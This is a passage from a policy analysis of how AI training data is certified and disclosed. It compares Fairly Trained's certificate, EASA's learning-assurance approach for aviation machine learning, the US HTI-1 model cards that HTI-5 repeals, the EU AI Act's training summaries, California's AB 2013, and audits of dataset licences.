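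Fairly Trained was inviting applications on its home page in August 2026, but the scheme seems to have stopped growing. It still offers only one kind of certificate, although at its launch it promised others on questions such as whether developers need creators to opt in or only have to let them opt out. As of January 2026, the latest post on its blog was the August 2024 announcement.

### What the certificate covers

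Of the four claims a certificate could make, Fairly Trained's concerns origin, and only one aspect of it. A buyer learns that the sources were licensed, owned or free to use, but not what they were. The certificate would not help an accreditor of the kind Raff and colleagues wanted for medical AI judge whether the patients in a dataset were representative. On process, Fairly Trained looks at how the company vets suppliers and keeps records, but not at how it trained the model. It publishes nothing that would support a claim about integrity.

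The certificate does not cover a model's behaviour. A model trained on licensed songs can still write bad ones, and a poisoned document can have a valid licence. Choosing clean sources may incidentally improve behaviour. In 273 Ventures' own tests, for example, KL3M produced far less toxic text than other small models, which isn't surprising for a model trained on government documents. But certification did not depend on those results. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found in interviews with users that labels could ease worries about data, such as privacy, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address.

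Readers can easily take the certificate to mean more than it does. Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* described KL3M in its headline as free of copyright infringement. The scheme doesn't certify that, because a developer could infringe in good faith if a supplier sold it rights that the supplier didn't have. A developer could also be refused a certificate for training on books it had bought, although the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held such training to be fair use. VentureBeat called Fairly Trained an "independent auditing company", which overstates what it does, since it reviews written answers.

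### The case for a cheap certificate, and the risk of a false declaration

Even so, a narrow certificate can be useful to a buyer who mainly worries about breaking copyright law. Dan Holloway, in *Self Publishing News Fairly Trained Certifies Ethical AI*, doubted at first that the public understood copyright well enough to care about the label. The certification of KL3M, from a company that sells to law firms, suggested to him that the market might instead be customers who are afraid of doing something illegal. They have some reason to be cautious. Darapaneni and colleagues report that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another US case from June 2025, found the training transformative on the evidence before him but wrote that a plaintiff might well succeed by proving that AI-generated substitutes diluted the market. A law firm that uses a fully licensed model doesn't have to predict how later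 courts will rule on unlicensed training.

The price also matters. In its first year, a company with revenue below $100,000 pays $650, and one with revenue above $10 million pays $6,500. More rigorous schemes require much more of applicants. Under the rules in *Fairtrade Assurance*, FLOCERT, which certifies Fairtrade producers, must do the first audit on site and rejects the application if its auditor can't travel there. Fairwork's *Certification FAQs* gives a typical timeline of 6 to 12 months for a certificate covering working conditions in AI supply chains. Few music start-ups could pay for months of inspection to prove something that most of their competitors don't claim.

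Newton-Rex's main defence of relying on trust was that companies that train without licences are "pretty open about it". This was a fair point in 2024, because a company that considers its scraping legal has little reason to hide it. The first applicants were probably sincere too. The KL3M team, for instance, later wrote in *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) that questionable data collection was the most fundamental criticism of language models. But the argument weakens as the label becomes more valuable. The company with the strongest motive to lie is one that advertises licensed data, runs short of it and quietly adds a scraped collection. An honest company could also end up using scraped data through one employee's carelessness.

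Either error could go unnoticed for years. Outsiders don't have the list of sources, so they would have to wait for an employee to speak up, a lawsuit to force disclosure, or the model to reproduce a work its developer never licensed. Researchers are developing ways to check declared data against the finished weights, but Fairly Trained doesn't require such a test. Its fees couldn't pay for much inspection either. Even if all sixteen certified companies paid the top rate, they would bring in $96,000 a year. Most of that income also depends on approving applicants, because they pay the larger, annual fee only if they are certified.

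Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*, propose making audits of training data mandatory and paying employees who report unauthorised use. The rewards seem more promising, because an employee may know about a dataset that the company never showed its auditors. Both would need legislation, but Fairly Trained could make a modest improvement on its own. It already requires certified companies to keep records of the data used in each training run, and it could pick one company at random each year and ask to see them. A company could falsify those records too, but that takes more work, and usually more people, than leaving a dataset off a form.

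## Aviation and health software: regulators that ask for development records

Aviation authorities can demand development records, whereas Fairly Trained reads what applicants write about their data and takes most of it on trust. To get aircraft software approved, a manufacturer has to show how its engineers built it, and the European Union's aviation regulator is extending this practice to machine learning. In the United States, a certification rule for health software has required developers to tell hospitals about the data behind their predictive tools, but in October 2026 the government decided to drop that requirement.

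### Why aviation authorities examine how software was made

The worst failures in aviation have to be so rare that nobody can measure their rate in advance. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic used for the 250 reviewed prescriptions, establishing that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Authorities therefore also look at how the engineers worked, on the reasonable theory that a careful process leaves fewer mistakes.

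The main standard for conventional software is DO-178C, whose European edition is ED-12C. Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is close to the ground and its landing gear is up. Engineers write this as a requirement, break it into more detailed requirements and write code for each. They test the code and keep a record that links every requirement to its code and its tests. The links must work in both directions so that engineers can find requirements that have no code, as well as code that has no requirement and could do something nobody asked for.

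The more harm a failure could cause, the more evidence the manufacturer needs. For the most critical software, the tests have to run every statement in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The landing-gear warning needs three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. An assessor can ask which requirement any line of code serves and which test covers it.

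This does not work for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Engineers can write the overall requirement but can't break it down into rules about pixels, which is why they turned to machine learning. The code that runs the network is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so processing a single image may run nearly all of it. The tests could then satisfy the coverage rule but show almost nothing about whether the network recognises runways. That depends on the weights, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to the requirement it serves.

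Manufacturers still have good reason to want such systems for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily handle. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of perception in poor visibility and predicting optimal flight paths.

If a network's weights stay fixed after approval, engineers can normally make it give the same output for the same input every time. The difficulty is that they can't trace its behaviour back to a requirement. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards committee on AI, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for such a network.

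### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning in aircraft "learning assurance". Engineers can't trace requirements to individual weights, so they trace them to the data and the training process. The idea came out of a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*.

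The manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the network has to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For the runway detector, these might include the distance to the runway, the light, the weather and the surface. The manufacturer then uses these conditions to derive requirements for the data, such as how varied the images and how accurate the labels must be.

Engineers who sort the images by condition can find gaps that they would miss if they knew only the total. Six bands of distance, four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and three surfaces make 360 combinations. A collection of 36,000 images averages 100 per combination, yet it may have no images of a snow-covered runway at dusk.

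The next step is data management, in which the manufacturer records where the images came from and what its staff did to them, including labelling, cropping and discarding. It also checks the resulting dataset against the data requirements and keeps the test images apart from the training images. Splitting them at random isn't enough, because two frames from the same landing are nearly identical. If one is in each set, the network is in effect tested on an image it was trained on.

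The training records cover the network's design, the training method, the settings and the results. The manufacturer has to show that the trained network performs well on images that weren't used in training and that small disturbances don't degrade its performance. Finally, engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, often compressing it. The converted network is a different model from the one they trained, so they have to check that it still behaves as required.

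With these records, an assessor worried about snow could find the requirement for snow images, then the images themselves, their source and the people who labelled them. Here the lineage records support a claim about the network's behaviour because the manufacturer also has to state and defend a premise that the records alone do not supply, that the data resemble the inputs the network will receive in use.

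That premise is still much weaker than a trace through conventional code. Engineers decide which conditions to list, and if they overlook one that matters, the table of combinations will look complete without it. The hospital labels in the Data Science Bowl were a hidden factor of this kind. Also, even if the network makes no errors on 100 independent test images of one combination, its true error rate for that combination could still be about 3%, far above one in a billion.

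EASA's framework combines learning assurance with an analysis of the system's trustworthiness, requirements on how people work with it, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A manufacturer might, for instance, add a conventional monitor that rejects implausible outputs, or leave the decision to the pilot. When such measures limit the harm an undetected error can do, the manufacturer has less to prove with its training evidence.

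Requiring representative data also leaves open what counts as proof. EASA managed a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance requirements. The United States has been working on similar problems, but *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government research report, still found uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

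The method best suits a small network with one task and data that the manufacturer collected itself. If the manufacturer started from another company's pretrained network, it would have to account for images it never chose and perhaps can't obtain. A general-purpose language model would be harder still, since nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it, and a table of combinations needs such a list.

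### European rules and an industry standard, both unfinished

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and says the proposal should maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them.

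The proposal sets out a generic framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write that framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. The regulations it lists for amendment include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone airspace and aerodromes.

Industry is writing the more detailed engineering standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on it since 2019 and has published a taxonomy and a statement of concerns about the existing approach, but not yet the standard. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft that August and September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development, and the committee's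 page gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

The committee's members come from companies, authorities and universities, and its two chairs work for Airbus and Thales. In aviation, the companies that build the equipment often help write a standard, and the authority decides whether to accept compliance with it as evidence. This brings in people who know what is feasible, but it also lets future applicants help write the standard they will be assessed against. Until the standard and the European rules are finished, a manufacturer has to agree with the authority on what evidence is enough for each project.

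### A label for predictive tools in American hospitals

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. A certificate indicates that the technology is secure and functional, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Certification is nominally voluntary, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software.

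Many of these records systems include predictive tools, such as one that warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. ONC's HTI-1 rule, completed around the start of 2024, required developers to provide 31 "source attributes" for each such tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024 and explains that users had to be able to read the information in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. Many people called the result a model card. It also covered the tool's developer, funding, intended use and known risks, but a large share of it was about data:

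| Subject | What the developer had to describe |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | The criteria for including and excluding data; how well the data represented different demographic groups; their relevance to the setting where the tool would be used |
| Inputs | Any use of characteristics such as race, sex, age, social circumstances and health assessments |
| Testing on data from the same source | Measures of validity and fairness |
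| Testing on data from elsewhere | Where the data came from and whom they represented; who did the testing and how; the results |
| Use after release | How to monitor validity and fairness over time, including on local data |

Separating the two kinds of test was a good idea, because a gap between their results could expose a model that had learned to recognise the hospital. However, the rule didn't require developers to run the outside test. They could state that the information was unavailable, which was still useful to know.

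The label recorded little about lineage. A developer had to describe the training data but did not have to identify the exact datasets or supply hashes. The list also had no entry for a base model or a teacher model. Someone who fine-tuned a language model to summarise the risk of readmission could describe the hospital records used in fine-tuning but say little about the model's earlier training.

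The company that sold the certified software was responsible for supplying the attributes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that such companies didn't have to offer predictive tools, but had to provide the attributes if they did. A company that included another firm's tool in its product therefore had to get the information from that firm. If a hospital built a tool itself or bought one separately, the seller of its records system didn't have to describe that tool's training data.

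### The decision to remove it

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would end the model-card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two reasons, a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

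According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. The American Hospital Association supported much of it but asked ONC to keep the criterion on decision-support tools unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet the tools themselves.

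ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It gave up most of the proposed cuts, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but went ahead with this one. The source attribute requirement and a related duty to manage the tools' risks end on 28 December 2026. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but hasn't committed to new disclosures.

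ONC's main argument was that hardly anyone read the cards. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* attributes this finding to developers, who reported that most clinical users did not use the information. Developers pay to comply with the requirement, so they have an interest in its removal. Their claim is still easy to believe, because a doctor responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to look up the demographic make-up of the training set first.

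Clinicians were probably never the most important readers of the cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the card requirement, and that some said the cards were really for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. A committee may read a card once, before it approves a tool for thousands of patients. Counting how often clinicians open the card would miss that use almost entirely. A better test would be whether the cards changed what hospitals bought or how they set the tools up. ONC proposed to remove the requirement less than a year after it took effect, which left little time to measure those changes.

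The office also argued that compliance discouraged investment. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year continued indefinitely. That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out that ONC assumes developers will invest the savings instead of lowering prices for hospitals.

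ONC's last argument was that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Neither fully replaces the model card requirement. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools in records systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. The model card provided this information. From 28 December, providers will still have that duty, but no federal certification rule will require sellers to give them the information.

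### An assessor who tests, a user who reads

An aviation assessor can refuse approval if the records are poor. She can ask for the original images, check a sample of the labels, and trace a requirement to the test meant to cover it. A manufacturer could still deceive her, but it would have to make a large set of connected records consistent.

In the health scheme, nobody had the job of checking whether the description of the training data was true. The certificate covered the records software, and the certifier only had to establish that the software could display the attributes. Mintz explains that the information was meant to help users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and safe. A hospital that read about a training set of 200,000 patients could not see the patients' records or count them. A false entry might have put the developer's certification at risk, but only if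 someone discovered it.

Hospitals know their own patients better than a central assessor does. Suppose a developer trained a tool on data from adults at large city hospitals. A small rural hospital with mostly elderly patients could see from the card that the tool might not suit it, even if the tool worked well elsewhere. The hospital could then test the tool on its own past cases before using it. No single certificate could establish whether a tool suits every hospital, so there is a case for giving users the data description even if an assessor has already checked it.

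The aviation method would be expensive to copy. An aircraft manufacturer may sell one approved system for decades and can spread the cost of the evidence over many sales, but a hospital may run dozens of predictive tools that developers update often. Spot checks on a few model cards each year, like those Fairly Trained could make, would have cost much less, but HTI-1 did not include them.

Hospitals can still ask for the information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every model update. A large hospital group may get this, and might also negotiate a right to inspect the data. A small clinic has much less bargaining power and will probably have to accept whatever description the seller gives.

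## Training-data disclosure in the European Union and California

The EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) require developers of generative AI to describe their training data to the public. Both laws are newer than HTI-1, whose model cards were written for hospitals. The EU requirement took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Neither law provides a certificate based on these descriptions, but they are often the only account of the training data that outsiders can get.

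### Who sees what under the AI Act

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (the "provider") must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and can be built into other companies' products. Large language models are the main example. Open-source models are not exempt from this requirement.

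Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. This documentation is much closer to a lineage record. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must describe the training process, the reasons for the main design choices and the computing power used. It must also cover where the data came from, how the provider selected and filtered them, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources. The public doesn't see this documentation, and most open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

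The EU AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. The training data for these systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must document where the data came from and how it was prepared. Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

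For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can also do so if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body.

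A notified body has roughly the powers that a certifier of training data would want. It examines the documentation, can obtain access to the training and test data, and issues a certificate if satisfied. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The high-risk duties did not yet apply in August 2026, so nobody knows how thoroughly notified bodies will use these powers.

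The assessment also covers the finished system, and a general-purpose model doesn't need a separate assessment. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model rented from a supplier can show an assessor its own fine-tuning data. The supplier must give the company some information about the type and provenance of the original training data, but doesn't have to hand over the data.

### What the public template asks for

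The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form providers must complete. It covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

| Part of the form | What the provider must state | What it can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider and model | Contact details; model version; any general-purpose model it was modified from; date of release in the EU | A hash of the model |
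| Data overall | Kinds of media; size, in one of three bands; types of content; languages; latest collection date | Exact size; the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any; kinds of media | Names of the licensors and datasets |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
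| Scraped data | Crawlers and their behaviour; dates; types of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | All other domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether the provider used any; which services it came from | The amount |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others | Prompts and outputs |
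| Other sources | A description in prose | Details of individual datasets |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | How the filters work |

The size bands are very wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both KL3M, with about 350 billion, and Olmo 3, with about 6 trillion.

A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for the same kind of media. A developer that took 6 trillion tokens of text from public datasets could therefore leave unnamed a collection of 180 billion tokens, which is 1.5 million books at 120,000 tokens each. The developer would still have to describe the collection in general terms, but an author would struggle to tell from that description whether it included her books.

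Owners of small websites have a similar problem. A personal blog is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains that a developer must list, even if the developer copied all of it. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell site owners on request whether they scraped a particular site.

The template records lineage better than HTI-1, which had no entry for a base or teacher model. A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, names the original model and links to that model's summary if there is one. A reader could in principle follow these links back to the first base model, but the links may stop before then because models released before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027.

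### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a large developer completes the form. It is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI ticks the highest band for text, images, audio and video.

The summary lists a single public dataset, Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, and doesn't specify which versions OpenAI used. The template calls for the top 10% of domains, but OpenAI gives categories, such as academic repositories, government resources and community sites. The Commission's notice slightly supports this approach because it refers to a summary of domain names in "narrative form", but the template clearly calls for a list and suggests supplying it as a downloadable file.

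The template has yes and no boxes for whether a company has signed commercial licences with rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to unpublished archives.

In its summary, OpenAI says its own crawling ran from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in 2015. Some of the material presumably came from earlier collections made by others, but the summary includes no explanation of the early start date.

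Astra's lineage is only partly clear. OpenAI states that Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model, but that it was trained on synthetic data produced by models "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". Unnamed specialised models, some from other companies, produced more. GPT-5.6 is a family of at least three models, and a reader can't tell which of them produced data for Astra. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, lists a public summary for one of the three (Luna), but the group could find none for the other two (Sol and Terra).

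Some of the answers are useful. Website owners learn that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot and is designed to follow instructions not to collect a site's content for training. ChatGPT users learn that OpenAI may have trained Astra on their conversations, depending on their privacy settings.

### How complete the summaries are

Large developers were slow to publish anything. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with only very brief descriptions of the training data.

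*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turned the template into 242 questions and used them to score the summaries it found. In January 2026 it found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, but it did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft that might not have been meant as a summary.

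The best document came from the Swiss AI Initiative, for its Apertus models. It scored 93% for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and 97% for usefulness (whether readers could find and understand it). Microsoft's document, for Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%. In answer to one question about the use of public data, Microsoft said only that it follows the law on personal information.

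These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form. The evaluators had no access to the training data, so they could not detect a plausible false entry. One evaluator scored each summary and a second then checked the score with the first, so the complete agreement they report is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent scores would have been.

BRIA AI's summary earned an A for usefulness, although the template required it to disclose very little. The summary describes training only on licensed data, and a full answer under that heading consists of a "yes" and a few ticks for the kinds of media. Buyers therefore can't check BRIA's claim about licensed data.

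More summaries appeared when enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported that none of the 39 summaries it found named the specific websites the provider had crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version. The summaries were also hard to find, and some were hedged so heavily that it was unclear whether the provider had taken a particular step.

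By December the group had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ for transparency or above C for usefulness. Most of the highest grades went to small European developers. The group also listed 46 models whose summaries it could not find but believed were required.

### What the Commission can do about it

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

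The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

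The office's aims are more limited than these powers suggest. The European Commission states that the office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the provider used a particular work. The office could easily object to a missing list of domains. To find a domain wrongly left off the list, it would have to ask for the technical documentation and compare it with the list, and the provider writes both.

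The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rights holders must still prove in court that a developer used their work. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) had called for more detail for this reason.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 applies to generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that developers post a "high-level summary of the datasets" they used, covering twelve topics:

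- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
- the types of data points
- whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
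- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing by the developer, and its purpose
- when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's list is broader than the EU template in some respects. For example, it covers dates of first use and requires the number of data points rather than a choice between three bands. But developers can answer several items with only a yes or no. A developer that used synthetic data doesn't have to name the model that produced it, so a student model's teacher can go undisclosed. The law also prescribes no form, sets no specific penalty, and doesn't provide for anyone to check the summary.

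xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law days before it took effect. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. It argues that the law is too vague and makes it give up valuable information without compensation.

Federal judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional.

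xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it makes companies give consumers facts that help them choose a product, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), published that month by a policy group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year. It added that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

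### Trade secrets

xAI's main complaint is that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in the words of its lawsuit as quoted by Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its later request for an injunction added that developers spend a great deal of time and money finding good data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

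xAI's trade-secret argument has some merit. The Olmo team had to decide which 6 trillion tokens to train on and which material to repeat, and a competitor that knew those choices could skip many failed experiments. A selection of public material can be a valuable secret even if each item is freely available. A shop's customer list, for example, is often a trade secret even though the customers' names are in the phone book. CAIDP's objection that much of what xAI wants to protect came from other people therefore doesn't settle the matter.

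The argument is much weaker against most of what these laws require. A rival gains little from learning that a dataset contains personal information or that a developer used Common Crawl. The Commission also left out what a competitor would most want, such as the exact mix of sources. Open Future (2024) accepted that some secrets deserve protection but argued that they should not be a blanket reason to withhold information from those with a legitimate need for it.

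Developers also have a legal reason to be vague, since a list of sources helps anyone thinking of suing. The Law Society of Ireland warns that EU disclosures may expose providers to legal claims in other countries. After the *Bartz* settlement, any developer with a doubtful source in its data would hesitate to name it. Supporters of disclosure want it largely because it helps people find and challenge such sources.

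The trade-secret argument is mainly an objection to publication. An aviation assessor can examine a manufacturer's images and labels without showing them to competitors, and a certifier bound by confidentiality could do the same with training records. xAI could therefore win its case without weakening the argument for letting a certifier see those records.

### What a certifier could check

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) observes that policymakers want these disclosures to work like nutrition labels. The comparison is incomplete because an inspector can check a nutrition label by testing the food, but can check a model's label only against records that the developer holds. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) propose signed AI bills of materials as stronger evidence than a developer's own statements.

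A certifier could still use a public summary to test some claims about origin. If a developer named a dataset and its exact version, the certifier could download it and search for her examination questions. The share she found would be a minimum for the share that had leaked. This search is nearly impossible if the developer names Common Crawl without a version. If developers published their lists of domains, website owners could compare them with their own server logs. If OpenAI's list omitted a site that its crawler, GPTBot, had visited heavily, that would be a reason to ask OpenAI for an explanation. It would not prove the list false, because a developer may collect pages and never train on them.

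The collection date could be even more useful to an examiner who needs to know that her questions are newer than the training data. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI states that "some data" were collected no later than 6 August 2026, which, taken literally, gives no latest date for the rest. The summary is also meant to cover all later releases of the model. OpenAI could change "some" to "all" and give each release its own date without revealing trade secrets.

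Even a vague summary is a public statement by the company. If a lawsuit or a former employee later reveals an undeclared source, the summary is evidence that the company misled the public, and the Commission can fine it. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid outright falsehoods, but also to say as little as possible, because categories of data are much harder to disprove than a list of named sources.

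The technical documentation would be far more valuable to a certifier, but the Act gives only the authorities a right to demand it. A provider might also tidy up its records after a request arrives. The Commission could reduce that risk simply by requiring providers to publish a hash of the documentation with each summary. The hash would reveal nothing about the data, but it would let the AI Office check later that the documentation had not changed since the model was released.

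## Audits of existing dataset and model records

A developer that names its training datasets, as the EU template requires for large public ones, usually relies on records that other people wrote. Researchers who checked such records for openly published datasets and models found that many were missing or wrong, often because someone had copied a dataset or modified a model without including its history.

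### Tracing licences by hand

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of popular training data by lawyers and machine-learning researchers. They traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, which earlier developers had packaged into 44 collections. One of these, the Flan Collection, contains 450 datasets. A developer who lists "Flan" as a source is therefore correct, but a reader would still have to look up the histories of 450 datasets.

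For each dataset, the annotators gathered every licence mentioned in its paper, in the collection, and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data itself, because a licence for the accompanying code doesn't cover the data. They recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, and required adapted versions to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to find out where the text originally came from.

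Each website listed no licence for around 70% of the datasets. The annotators reduced that share to 31%, which means that much of the missing information existed and could be found by searching. On Hugging Face, for example, they found licences for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that had none listed.

A wrong licence is worse for a buyer than a missing one, because a missing licence at least prompts a question. The audit's figures show what would have happened to someone who took each site's "commercial use allowed" labels at face value:

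| Site | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Annotators agreed | Annotators found no licence | Annotators found a ban on commercial use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 519 | 349 | 112 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 | 164 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 | 31 | 7 |

The dataset licences listed on Papers with Code were correct about nine times in ten, and those on Hugging Face fewer than four times in ten. Mahari and colleagues attributed many of the errors to contributors who mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

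The audit's finding that Hugging Face labelled 27% of all the datasets too permissively includes restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence. The 122 datasets wrongly labelled as allowing commercial use are about 7% of the total. Even that number depends on the annotators' disputed choice to count OpenAI's terms of use, the second most common "licence" in the audit at 12.3%, as a ban on commercial use. The terms forbid customers to use the outputs of OpenAI's models to develop competing models. But they are a contract, so they may not bind someone who merely downloads a dataset that a customer made.

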